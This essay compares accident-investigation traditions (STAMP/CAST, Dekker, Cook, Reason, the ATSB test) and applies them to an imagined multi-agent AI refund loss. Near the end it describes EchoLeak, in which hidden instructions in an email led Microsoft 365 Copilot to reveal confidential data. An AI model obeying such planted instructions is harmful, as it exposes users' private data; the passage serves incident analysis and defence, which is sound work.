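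In the refund case, the payment agent was responsible for paying the correct amount, and its unsafe control action was sending $5,000. The process model of an agent like this is roughly the text it has been given plus what its training makes it likely to assume. The text contained a number that had passed a check, and almost all earlier refunds had been in dollars.

The engineers were responsible for the message format. They had designed it when the company sold only in the United States, so it had no field for currency. Two weeks before the loss, the sales department opened a shop for customers in Japan, and nobody told the engineers. Their alerts did not help, because a run that pays the wrong amount finishes without an error. After learning about the new shop, the investigators return to their diagram, which did not include the sales department.

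The manager's unsafe control action was to drop the approval rule. Customers had been waiting two days for approval, and the reviewers had not rejected a refund in three months. The manager also thought that the checking agent compared each amount with the order, a natural assumption given its name. Dropping the rule was a reasonable decision based on this information.

The analysis looks for **flaws in the structure as a whole**. The handbook suggests looking at communication, economic pressure and changes over time, among other things. The company measured how fast it paid refunds but not how accurately. It also made two changes that were each reasonable on their own, but nobody was responsible for considering them together. The reviewers' clean record came from a period when every refund was in dollars, so it was no evidence about refunds in yen.

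The system was also weak because every agent after the lookup depended on the same unlabelled number. A second checking agent with the same information would have added little protection. Wong and Pawlicki make this point about hospitals, where a second physicist checking a treatment plan may miss the same error as the first because both are short of time.

**Recommend changes.** The company could make its payment software reject any amount that has no currency or does not match the order. It could send the manager a daily comparison of payments and orders, and require the engineers to review any new currency or change to the approval rules. CAST also calls for someone to take responsibility for each change and to check later whether it worked.

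A developer who blamed only the planning agent might also have thought to make the software reject unlabelled amounts, and that change alone would have prevented the loss. The longer analysis adds the daily comparison and the review of changes, which would help with mistakes unrelated to currency.

### What the log leaves out

A tool that has only the log could find much of this, including the missing currency and the weak check. It might even infer that the message format was at fault.

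It could not return any of the following findings:

- The manager dropped the approval rule because customers were waiting and reviewers had found nothing to reject.
- The manager was mistaken about what the checking agent did.
- Nobody received information about the accuracy of payments.
- The company began selling in yen without telling its engineers.
- Nobody examined the two changes together.

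Most of these are decisions that people made outside the run, or things that nobody did. Du and Chen acknowledge a similar limit in Audita, their auditing system. Its guarantees assume that agents, people and machines influence each other only through the recorded channel, and they note that an auditor working from the record can't see any other influence. Audita can count an omission as a cause, but only if someone had a duty to act at the time. The company had ended the duty to approve large refunds a month before the loss, so even a perfect record of the run would show no breach of that duty.

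The limit comes from the log, not from automation itself. An AI model that could read the company's configuration history and question its staff might carry out much of a CAST analysis. It would need access that most attribution tools don't have, and it would have to be allowed to give an answer other than a step number.

### STAMP applied to AI systems

Recent work on AI has mostly drawn on STPA, a companion to CAST that is used to look for possible losses before they happen. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) go through each part of a control loop and ask how the use of AI could make it fail. From this they develop a set of prompts for people who run AI systems, and they try the prompts out on the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They stress that the system may become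 dangerous even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it. But they cover only a simple control structure and leave systems with several agents, or with no single controller, to later work, so their prompts do not yet cover a case like the refund team.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the same tradition to AI more broadly. They count the organisation that builds and uses a model as part of the AI system, including its incentives and its procedures for approving changes. One of their examples is a model that helped decide which patients needed extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been concerned about bias.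 Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because the mistake was using cost to measure illness.

These studies make a reasonable case that the approach suits AI. One limit is that an analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws. The refund analysis left out the bank, which might have questioned the payment, and the developer of the underlying model, whose training may have made dollars the likely assumption. It also stopped at the manager, although somebody more senior presumably set the targets for speed. A company that investigates itself has an incentive to stop before the analysis reaches its directors.

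Another limit is that AI behaviour is learned. Engineers can read the rules of a conventional program and check whether they enforce a constraint. Telling an agent to state the currency makes it likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Analysts can list unsafe actions and put checks around the agent, but they can't be sure the list is complete. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can easily underestimate the range of things a system can do. They also criticise safety procedures that organisations carry out as rituals, without asking whether they reduce risk. A finished STAMP analysis could become such a ritual if a company treated it as proof of safety.

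STAMP analysis is also slow and demands a high level of professional knowledge, according to *A hybrid STAMP-fuzzy DEMATEL-ISM approach*, a study of building collapses in China. Paul Nelson, for example, who analyzed the Comair accident in a thesis, was both a pilot at the airline and an expert in human factors. The Chinese study adds that STAMP has no standard categories of cause, which makes it hard to compile statistics across many accidents. This may be the most serious objection for a company that relies on counting its failures.

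Leveson disputes the claim about cost, at least for STPA. She cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, an established method that examines how a process could deviate from its intended conditions. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the flaw without knowing about the fire.

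This result is impressive, but it comes from only one plant, where HAZOP had already missed the flaw before anyone tried STPA. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP had found the important problems. John Thomas, who co-wrote the study, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. None of this evidence measures how much work CAST takes, which includes interviewing people after a loss. It would be sensible to keep CAST for expensive failures and those that recur after repairs, and to use less demanding methods for the rest.

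### Leveson's dispute with Hollnagel

Critics of root-cause analysis do not all agree with each other. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the attempt to make as few things as possible go wrong "Safety-I". He prefers "Safety-II", which tries to make as many things as possible go right. In his view, things happen in basically the same way whether they turn out well or badly, so investigators should first learn how the work normally succeeds. Leveson set out an early version of her reply in *Safety III* (2020) and published another version in January 2026.

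She considers Safety-I a caricature. Hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and engineers have been trying to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century. She also finds "things that go right" too vague to guide anyone, and increasing them does not necessarily reduce the number of things that go wrong. A chemical plant can meet its production quota, which counts as something going right, while releasing more poison than before.

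Her strongest objection concerns learning from success. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated hundreds of patients before a design flaw caused a massive overdose. Someone studying those earlier treatments might have concluded that the machine was safe. When people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that the step is unnecessary, which is why the refunds manager dropped the approval rule.

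Hollnagel also relies on people's ability to notice trouble and adapt. Leveson replies that they can do this only if the system gives them timely information and a means to intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were highly trained, but the electrical equipment they needed was in a basement that the tsunami had flooded.

Leveson writes that she cannot see what Hollnagel means by things happening in the same way regardless of outcome, but her own hospital example suggests an answer. The nurse did what she had always done, and it had worked until the surgical procedure changed. To explain the event, investigators had to know what normal practice was and why it had been harmless. The same is true of the unlabelled numbers in the refund case. Leveson recommends that companies track the assumptions on which a safe design depends and watch for changes in them. To do that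 for refunds, someone would first have to work out why they usually went right.

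## The new view of human error and the objection to blame

Proponents of the new view begin with the fact that accidents often come out of work that usually goes right. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker traces their approach to research on pilots' mistakes that Paul Fitts and a colleague named Jones published in 1947. In Second World War aircraft, the flap handle was often beside the landing gear handle and felt much the same, so pilots confused them. Fitts and Jones found the label "pilot error" unsatisfactory and took it as a reason to examine the cockpit.

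### Why the action made sense

*Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) contrasts an old view of human error with a new one. Proponents of the old view think that systems are basically safe and that unreliable humans are the main threat to them. They try to improve safety through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. Proponents of the new view think that organisations give people conflicting goals, such as being punctual and being careful, and that people have to create safety while pursuing all of them. They regard an error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, so an investigator who finds one still has to explain it.

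The explanation relies on local rationality, which Dekker traces to Herbert Simon. People do what seems reasonable given their goals, their limited knowledge and whatever has their attention. "People do not come to work to do a bad job," Dekker writes. An investigator should therefore ask why an action made sense at the time. In the refund case, dropping the approval rule looked reasonable to the manager. Blaming the manager instead of the planning agent would only apply the old view one level up. Dekker makes this complaint about error classification systems, which often lead investigators to shift blame from a careless pilot to a careless supervisor.

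Knowing the outcome makes it hard to see a situation as the people in it did. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The investigators attributed the crew's errors partly to haste, citing remarks the pilots had made over more than half an hour. Dekker argues that each remark had its own context and that the investigators created the theme of hurry by putting them together. The aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left. The list showed that the information was available, but not that pilots busy with other tasks would have noticed it.

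Like Leveson, Dekker objects to explaining an accident by what people could have done to avoid it. Failure attribution identifies the decisive error in this way, so the objection bears directly on it. Dekker accepts that such reasoning can help people find ways to prevent future accidents. But saying that the planning agent could have asked for the currency does not explain why it didn't. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their definition of the decisive error explains why the agent acted as it did, so Dekker's objection does not refute the definition. The objection would apply to anyone who read the step number as an explanation.

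### Failures that are only jointly sufficient

The best-known argument against root causes comes from *How Complex Systems Fail*, by Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago. People who run hazardous systems build many defences, including backup equipment, training and rules, which stop most failures before they do harm. A disaster therefore requires several small failures to combine. Each may look harmless and each is necessary for the disaster, but only the combination is sufficient. Cook concludes that nobody can isolate a root cause, and that people name one because of a social need to blame something specific.

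The refund loss, with its five conditions, fits this description. Cook adds that complex systems always contain flaws and keep working despite them. An investigator who looks for flaws after an accident will find some, and would probably have found similar ones on an ordinary day. The company's agents had been passing numbers without a currency for as long as they had been paying refunds.

The argument is strongest for systems with many defences. An AI agent that works alone with no checks on its output can do damage through one invented fact, though only if somebody relies on it. Cook's conclusion also goes further than the premise supports. Five conditions can all be necessary for a loss but differ in how often they will recur or how easily someone can change them, and an investigator might reasonably single one out on those grounds.

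A post on Kitchen Soap, a blog about web engineering, applies Cook's argument to website outages and compares finding the root cause of a failure to finding the root cause of a success. It suggests that engineers keep looking for a root cause because managers want a quick answer, the people who built the system want an uncomfortable investigation to end, and the full story may be too complicated to hold in one's head. The post still recommends the five whys as a way to get people thinking.

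In *Safety-II in Practice* (2017), Erik Hollnagel gives a similar but more general diagnosis. He uses the name "causality credo" for the belief that bad outcomes happen because something has gone wrong, and that investigators with enough evidence can find the causes and remove them. In an earlier book, which Farnam Street quotes, he writes that people look for causes even where there are none, because unpredictable events make them feel they have lost control. But he accepts that when a machine built to behave predictably fails, people are fully justified in looking for the reason. This concession is harder to apply to AI agents, because they are machines but the same agent can respond differently to the same request.

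### The argument from complexity

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, try to explain what is wrong in principle with the search for causes. They distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated, but engineers can take it apart and describe how it works. It becomes part of a complex system when an airline puts it into service, with tired crews, different languages and pressure to keep to a schedule. Each part of a complex system responds to the information available to it, which never covers the whole system. The system's behaviour comes from how the parts interact, so examining each part separately will not explain it.

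They argue that investigators nevertheless tend to treat accidents like problems in Newtonian mechanics. For example, investigators expect a terrible accident to have been caused by a terrible mistake. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 suggests that ordinary decisions can also lead to disaster. NASA had gradually come to treat foam falling from the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance issue instead of a danger to the flight. This was one of tens of thousands of assessments, each of which could be quite reasonable given what the people making it knew at the time.

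Sometimes an investigator finds no mistake. After two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, the researcher Scott Snook began by looking for whoever had failed. Each time he studied the evidence he came away more sympathetic, and he began to ask what could explain the event if nobody had done anything wrong. His findings support the claim that an accident can happen without anyone behaving abnormally. Dekker and colleagues go further and take them to mean that bad effects can happen without causes, but the fighters' missiles were a cause of the deaths.

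Another assumption is that people could have foreseen the harm if they had tried harder. In Newton's physics, anyone who knew the exact state of a system and the laws governing it could predict its future. Nobody has such knowledge of an organisation, so decision-makers can judge only how likely an outcome is. This is a good reply to someone who says the refunds manager should have known the company would overpay, but a weaker one to the law of negligence, which Dekker and colleagues also criticise. The legal standard they quote depends on whether harm was reasonably foreseeable and likely, and a person can meet or fail it without being able to predict the future.

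Investigators also assume that they can work backward from the accident to reconstruct each earlier state of the system. Dekker and colleagues object that a complex system keeps changing, partly in response to the accident, so investigators are no longer examining the system that failed. Much of what shaped people's decisions, such as unofficial routines and colleagues' expectations of one another, was also never recorded.

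Finally, they reject the idea that a good enough investigation would arrive at one true story. In the essay on punishment, Dekker writes, "We don't find causes. We construct cause." A Singapore Airlines crew at Taipei, for example, once tried to take off from a closed runway. One light on the taxiway had burned out, and the explanation could end there. It could also include the fact that the airport was not bound by international rules on lights and signs, because Taiwan is outside the United Nations as a result of the conflict between China's communists and nationalists. The evidence doesn't determine where an investigator should stop.

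Dekker and colleagues recommend that investigators collect accounts from people in different positions and keep their conclusions open to revision. They don't consider every account equally good, but they say no procedure can decide which one is correct. This gives a company little help in deciding what to change. Their argument is most convincing when applied to the choices investigators make about which conditions to include and where to stop tracing causes. It is less convincing when applied to whether the light had burned out, or whether a working light would have made a difference, because investigators don't choose those facts.

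### How an investigation produces a scapegoat

The objection to blame is less philosophical. Single explanations are common in the United States, and Dekker and colleagues cite an analysis of aviation accidents investigated there between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96% of these accidents largely to the flight crew and reported people as the only cause in 81%. Dekker uses an earlier accident to show what such explanations leave out.

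ValuJet flight 592 crashed after takeoff from Miami in 1996, killing 110 people. Oxygen generators in the cargo hold had caught fire. Employees of SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had removed the generators from other aircraft and failed to fit safety caps over their firing pins. Prosecutors charged the employees. The editor of an aviation magazine approved, writing that people needed some fear of prosecution if they did not do their jobs correctly.

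Scapegoating after an accident begins with hindsight. Once people know that the generators caught fire, the missing caps stand out from everything else the mechanics did. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in three experiments. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (2005), people who knew how an event ended tended to see that ending as relatively inevitable.

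The investigator then describes the most noticeable act as a decision. Somebody must have made that decision, so the investigation shifts from what happened to who did it. Punishing or dismissing that person feels like a remedy, because the person did contribute to the accident and will not do so again. Dekker argues that it is also comforting, since it lets everyone else keep believing that the system is safe apart from a few "bad apples". It also lets an organisation under pressure to respond show that it has fixed something.

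However, the conditions that produced the act remain. SabreTech's mechanics were replacing generators that had "expired", or reached the end of their approved lives. The instructions told them to fit a cap if a generator had not been "expended", or used. Many of the workers were Spanish speakers, and 72 people logged 910 hours on the job over several weeks. There were also no caps in Miami. If SabreTech had dismissed all its mechanics, their replacements would have had the same instructions and no caps.

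Punishment may also leave the company knowing less, because workers who have seen a colleague prosecuted have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes, including those that have not yet hurt anyone. Dekker concludes that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive. The ValuJet case shows only that punishing the mechanics would have done nothing about the reasons they left the caps off. A company could in principle discipline a worker and also order the caps.

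### Blame, silence and AI agents

Dekker and Cook were writing about people, and their point about fear and silence does not carry over directly to AI agents. A developer can call the planning agent responsible for the refund loss without making it less likely to report its next mistake or making its logs less detailed. Training might still discourage reporting if it rewarded runs that looked clean and penalised those in which the agent reported a problem. The remedy would be to change what the training rewards.

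The argument does apply to the people around the agent. Only the manager can explain why the company dropped the approval rule, and only the engineers know that nobody told them about the shop in Japan. If they expect punishment, they have good reason to let the investigation end with the planning agent. An agent is a convenient scapegoat because it has no reputation or lawyer, and colleagues lose nothing by blaming it. Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the automated system. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone.

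Cook's warning about narrow repairs is less persuasive for software. Cook says that measures aimed at the last step before an accident achieve little, because the same combination of small failures is unlikely to recur. In the refund system it would recur with each customer who was owed yen, because the agents' instructions and message format stay the same until somebody changes them. Correcting one step could therefore prevent many identical losses, even if it left the company open to different ones.

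Dekker considers it meaningless to tabulate human errors from different accidents, because the label removes each act from the circumstances that explain it. This objection is weaker for repeated runs of one system, because a thousand runs of one refund system have far more in common than a thousand aviation accidents. If the lookup agent leaves out the currency in 300 of those runs, that number measures how often the system fails this way, although it does not explain the omission.

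### Replacing the model

A company can respond to an agent's failure by retraining or replacing the model, which resembles dismissing a worker. Most of the usual repairs for agents have counterparts in the old view of human error. Choosing a different model corresponds to selecting different workers, and adding a line to the prompt corresponds to adding a procedure.

There are reasons to take such repairs more seriously than the dismissal of a mechanic. Models differ in how often they make a given mistake, and a change to one model affects every agent that runs on it. A prompt is also harder to classify than a rule for workers, because it contains the agent's instructions but is also part of the conditions in which the agent acts, much like the layout of a cockpit. Improving a prompt could therefore be the kind of change that Fitts and Jones wanted.

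A developer can also test whether the model was the problem, which an airline can't easily do with a pilot. One test replaces only the model and keeps the prompt, tools and earlier messages the same. The other keeps the model and changes one of the conditions, for example by adding a currency field to the message format. Suppose five different models all leave out the currency at about the same rate, and the new field almost eliminates the mistake. Replacing the original model would then have removed a supposed bad apple without fixing the problem. If the original model fails often and the other four hardly ever do, replacing it would largely fix the problem.

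Even a real repair may be incomplete. A better model might ask for the currency every time, but the manager would still not be told whether payments were accurate. The new model may also fail in new ways, since Cook observes that changes that remove familiar failures often introduce unfamiliar ones. Liao and Liang's experiments are another reason for caution, because repairs chosen using an agent's successor suited the original agent badly.

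### Local rationality without a mind to reconstruct

Local rationality describes people's actions as depending on their knowledge, goals and circumstances. It also presumes that people generally mean to do a good job, but there is no similar reason to presume this of an AI agent. Training can leave a model with tendencies that no sensible employee would share, such as making up a price when it can't find one. Looking for the good sense in such an act could mislead an investigator.

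The description applies much better to agents if the investigator asks what made an action likely. Dekker advises investigators to begin with the situation instead of the mind. They should describe the events in plain language, establish how the situation changed, and work out which information people could have noticed. This last step is partly guesswork with a pilot, but an investigator studying an agent can read the exact text the model received before it acted, if the company kept it.

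Text that was available to an agent did not necessarily influence it, just as a pilot may not notice an instrument in front of them. The investigator can test whether it did by changing the text and running the step again. In the refund case, suppose the planning agent's context included twenty earlier refunds, all in dollars. The investigator could repeat step 1 a hundred times with that history and a hundred times with a few of the twenty refunds changed to yen. If the agent asked for the currency in 3 of the first hundred runs and 80 of the second, the history would explain much of the omission. Asking the agent why it left out the currency would be less reliable, because its answer would be new text written after the event and might have little to do with what produced the original request.

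The same technique weakens the claim that investigators can never go back to the system that failed. A developer who has saved the model version, settings and messages can recreate much of what the planning agent faced. Repeated runs also make foreseeability measurable, since they show how often a request like this one leads to the wrong payment. But nobody can rerun what happened in the company during the month when the manager dropped the approval rule and the sales department opened its new shop.

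Reruns do not remove hindsight either, because the investigator still decides which step to repeat and which text to change. An investigator could check for hindsight by mixing the opening steps of failed and successful runs, hiding the endings, and asking a reviewer or a judging model to mark the mistakes. If the reviewer or model marked the missing currency just as often in successful runs, the omission was normal practice, which would still need correcting but would not distinguish the failed run from the others.

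### Cooper's objection

Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, argues that the new view consists of untested ideas. He uses "new view" for a group of approaches to managing workplace safety, including Hollnagel's Safety-II and Dekker's "Safety Differently". He cites a review of 472 works on resilience engineering, the theory behind these approaches. The review reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety. Another review covered 46 works on safety management and found no quantitative studies of whether the theory was useful. Cooper also objects that proponents of the new view rely on established methods, so if injuries did fall, nobody could tell whether the new ideas were the cause.

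Cooper thinks some of the advice could be dangerous. Dekker and Hollnagel want companies to give workers more control over safety. His counterexample is deep-sea fishing, where captains decide for themselves and keep fishing as conditions worsen. He cites evidence that fatal incidents fall by half when the industry has formal safety structures. He also rejects the argument from complexity, because he thinks most organisations are merely complicated and that analysis can find the causes of their problems. Much of the refund system looks complicated in this sense, since a developer can take it apart and test each agent. The sales department's decision to open a shop in Japan fits the description less well.

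The best reply is that Cooper mainly criticises a set of management programmes, while the argument about blame concerns how to investigate accidents. The premises of that argument have some empirical support. Fischhoff tested hindsight experimentally, and Fitts and Jones linked pilots' mistakes to cockpit design. Companies could accept both findings without giving workers control over safety.

Cooper's measure of success is also open to question. He wants proponents to show that their ideas reduce incidents and injuries, but incident counts depend on whether people report incidents. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite research on Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, which found that construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher death rates. The correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.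 They also cite a finding that passengers were more likely to die on airlines that reported fewer incidents. A company that punished people for reporting mistakes could therefore appear to improve on Cooper's measure while becoming more dangerous.

These correlations do not establish that blame kept reporting low, or that a new-view programme would have saved lives. Reporting may have improved in the same places where work became safer for other reasons. Cooper acknowledges that some companies suppress reports, but deaths are much harder to hide than minor incidents, so he could ask proponents to show a reduction in deaths. On the evidence he reviews, they had not done so by 2020. The research supports the new view's warnings about hindsight more strongly than the claim that it reduces accidents.

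Developers of AI agents could test that promise more easily than an airline could. They could randomly split a large set of failed runs in two. For one half, they would correct only the agent that an attribution tool identified. For the other, they would change the conditions that made the identified agent's mistake likely. They could then run both repaired systems on new tasks and compare how often each failed, including in ways not seen in the original runs.

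## The case for keeping causal analysis but listing several causes

After a loss, a company can both correct the agent and change the conditions around it, because each acts on a cause. Many accident investigators have worked on that basis for decades. They agree with Cook that a serious accident usually needs several failures at once. Cook concludes that nobody can isolate a root cause, but these investigators isolate several causes and report them together.

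### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, created the best-known illustration of this position. He compared an organisation's layers of defence, such as training, alarms and inspections, to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses or gaps in each defence, and they move as staff, equipment and workloads change. A hazard that passes through one slice is normally stopped by the next, so an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

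Reason distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by the people operating the system, such as pilots and nurses. Latent conditions are existing weaknesses, often caused by decisions about design, staffing or money, that can lie dormant for years. In a pharmacy, keeping two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf is a latent condition, and picking up the wrong box is an active failure.

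Latent conditions can also cause an accident without any mistake on the front line. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as examples. The crews did nothing unsafe, and both accidents resulted from decisions managers had made before launch.

In the refund case, the hazard was a number with no currency. Three slices could have stopped it before it reached the bank: the checking agent, the payment agent's confirmation of the currency, and a person's approval. The first two had holes, and the manager had removed the third. The agents' mistakes were active failures, while the missing approval rule and the lack of a currency field in the message format were latent conditions.

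### Hopkins's reply to Leveson and Dekker

Andrew Hopkins, of the Australian National University, wrote his essay for a volume in Reason's honour. He quotes Leveson's claim that Reason had "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese in place of dominoes, and argues that she has confused two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, when one barrier fails, the next normally holds. Each failed barrier is therefore a but-for cause of the accident, but none is sufficient by itself.

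According to Hopkins, Heinrich's domino metaphor did not fit even his own theory. Heinrich wrote that a person with faults might never act unsafely, and that an unsafe act might not lead to an accident.

Leveson also charges that the model assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors and misses causes that date back years. Hopkins answers each charge by citing Reason's 1997 book, in which Reason traced unsafe acts back to the workplace and the organisation and allowed for several latent conditions at once. Hopkins's rebuttal is convincing, since a latent condition is by definition one that may have existed for years before an accident. Hopkins does not dispute Leveson's own theory, which he considers very similar to Reason's.

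Dekker complains that Reason's model belongs to a Newtonian view of the world. In a passage that Hopkins quotes, Dekker derives from Newton's third law the idea that every effect must have an equal cause, and objects that banal decisions can lead to disasters. Hopkins replies that the law is about forces. When a finger pulls a trigger, the trigger pushes back equally hard, but nothing in the law determines whether that force is proportionate to the death it causes. Hopkins is right about the physics, and Dekker's objection hardly applies to Reason's model, which consists of small failures.

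Their disagreement about prediction matters more. Dekker doubts the value of analyzing an accident in hindsight, because nobody could have known enough to predict it. Hopkins answers that people can prevent an accident by removing one necessary cause, even if they don't know a set of causes sufficient to predict it. Nobody could have predicted which refund would go wrong, but a reviewer who compared the payment with the order would have stopped this one.

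This is a good answer to the argument that complexity makes causal analysis impossible, although "would have stopped" is still a counterfactual claim.

Hopkins is less convincing on hindsight. He accepts that it distorts judgement when people are allocating blame, but calls it a virtue when they are trying to prevent the next accident, because they can see what the participants could not. Yet the bias can persist even when the aim is prevention. An investigator who overestimates how obvious the missing currency was might recommend telling the agents to be more careful, when a new message format would work better. There is also some evidence that counterfactual statements attract blame whatever their purpose. In *Counterfactuals and their implications*, a student thesis on aviation accident reports, van Rooij (2024) found that such statements often blame individuals.

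### Selecting causes that someone can control

Every accident has endless but-for causes. Hopkins gives the example of an injured worker who would have been unharmed if they had not gone to work that day. Likewise, the refund loss would not have happened if the customer had never bought anything. Hopkins proposes that investigators concentrate on the but-for causes that somebody can control, because those can lead to a repair.

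This is a sensible rule, but the investigator still has to decide whose control counts. The manager controls the approval rule, the engineers control the message format, and the developer of the underlying model controls its training. The easiest thing to change in the refund system is a line in the planning agent's instructions, so an investigator who favours whatever is easiest to control will pick something close to Heinrich's "most easily prevented cause". Dekker's claim that investigators construct causes therefore still holds, at least in the sense that they select them.

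The critics also have a fair point about barriers that fail together. Suppose three defences each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. If they all rely on the same information, they may fail together nearly one time in 100, because an error in that information can defeat all three. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the fault of the model.

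That is true, but a picture of separate slices gives an investigator no particular reason to look for a shared weakness. Leveson's diagrams give one by showing where each controller gets its information, which exposes weaknesses like the refund team's reliance on one unlabelled number.

### The Australian test for a contributing factor

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents without assigning blame. It bases its analysis on a version of Reason's model, but investigators use the model only to identify possible factors. They must then show that each factor existed and that it had an influence.

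The test for influence is counterfactual. According to the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), a "contributing safety factor" is an event or condition that increased risk, and without which at least one of the following would probably have been true:

- The accident would not have happened.
- Its harmful consequences would not have happened, or would have been less serious.
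- Another contributing safety factor would not have happened or existed.

The Bureau now says simply "contributing factor", and the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probable" as a likelihood of 66% or more.

The Bureau arrived at this wording after two less successful attempts. Until 1983, its aviation predecessor's reports gave "a cause". A tribunal criticised that body for naming only a pilot's action as the cause of one accident when other factors had also contributed. The predecessor then switched to listing "significant factors", without which the accident would not have occurred. But investigators usually read this strictly and included only factors whose connection to the accident was nearly certain. Reports could now name several causes, but this standard of proof excluded the more distant ones, so most reports still listed pilots' actions and technical problems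 and rarely mentioned problems in organisations.

The third condition in the current test deals with this. The ATSB gives the example of a shift roster that contributed to a ship running aground. Suppose three links connect the roster to the grounding, and each is 70% likely. If the links are independent, the chance that all three held is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An investigator who tested the roster directly against the grounding would leave it out, but ATSB investigators would include it because they test each link separately.

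Readers may mistake the roster for a probable cause of the grounding. Australia's aviation regulator raised a similar objection at the inquest into a fatal 2005 crash near Lockhart River, Queensland, when it called the 66% threshold too low. According to a government review cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the regulator's lawyers alleged an unintentional bias towards organisational influences. The coroner found no bias, but doubted that anyone could put a figure like 66% on a judgement about human behaviour.

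The regulator had a stake in this, since a method that looks for distant causes may well lead to it. It later accepted that testing link by link was clearly better for preventing accidents, but it still worried about how to communicate the findings. That seems right. Investigators could reduce the communication problem by reporting how likely they think the whole chain is.

The Bureau also excludes some but-for causes that would be useless to report. In one of its examples, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but the lateness did not make the journey more dangerous. In another, a crew takes off in a crosswind above their company's limit and hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. Taking off in that wind did increase risk, but it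 had no meaningful connection with the objects on the runway.

Investigators decide where to stop by asking whether they are still finding significant problems that an organisation could practicably address. They consider cost as well as risk, so they would not normally fault a small rail operator for lacking an automatic train protection system it could not afford.

### How it differs from the decisive-error test

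Both tests depend on what would have happened otherwise, but they allow different answers.

| | Decisive error | Contributing factor |
|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | An agent's action at a recorded step | Any event or condition that increased risk |
| What a change must achieve | The run succeeds | No accident, less harm, or the absence of another contributing factor |
| Certainty required | None stated | At least 66% |
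| What the investigator reports | The earliest step that qualifies | Every factor that qualifies |

All five but-for causes of the refund loss pass the Bureau's test, and the link-by-link rule adds others. The manager would probably have kept the approval rule if it had been clear that the checking agent never looked at the order, so this misunderstanding is a contributing factor. So is the sales department's silence about the shop in Japan, provided the engineers would probably have added a currency field if they had known about the shop.

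The lack of a daily comparison between payments and orders is harder to classify, because a comparison would have revealed the overpayment only after the money had been sent. Unless the company would probably have recovered the money, the ATSB would call the missing comparison an "other factor that increased risk", a category for problems that investigators think are important but cannot show to have contributed. A tool that returns one step number could not report any of these three findings.

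The word "probably" suits AI agents because developers can estimate the probability by rerunning the system. They would need to compare edited runs with unedited ones, as Liao and Liang did when they measured net gain. If a failed case succeeds in 80 of 100 reruns with nothing changed, almost any harmless edit to the prompt will appear to pass the 66% threshold.

### Three kinds of cause in agent incidents

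*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI, sorting possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and users). Contextual factors arise in a particular use and include an unclear task, a tool with too much access or a web page containing false information.

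Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs. It may have overlooked something, misinterpreted it, chosen a poor course of action or carried out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws an observer can see in the agent's output, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

Each category requires different evidence. To find system factors, an investigator needs the exact model version, the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and a record of recent changes. Finding contextual factors requires the user's request, any outside text the agent received, and details of its tools, including their permissions and errors. For cognitive errors, the most useful evidence is the agent's output and its reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. That text does not always reflect what led to the answer.

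Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for this evidence with EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public information showed that the scaffolding had not filtered out the email, but not whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors may need different fixes, and the reasoning trace could help show which one occurred.

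The refund case has plausible causes in all three categories.

| Category | Possible causes of the refund loss | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The message format had no currency field. The software released large payments without approval. Training may have made dollars the likely assumption. | Scaffolding code, change records, model version, access to the model for reruns |
| Contextual factors | The request for the amount was vague. The payment tool accepted a number with no currency. Nearly all earlier refunds were in dollars. | The text each agent received, tool documentation and settings |
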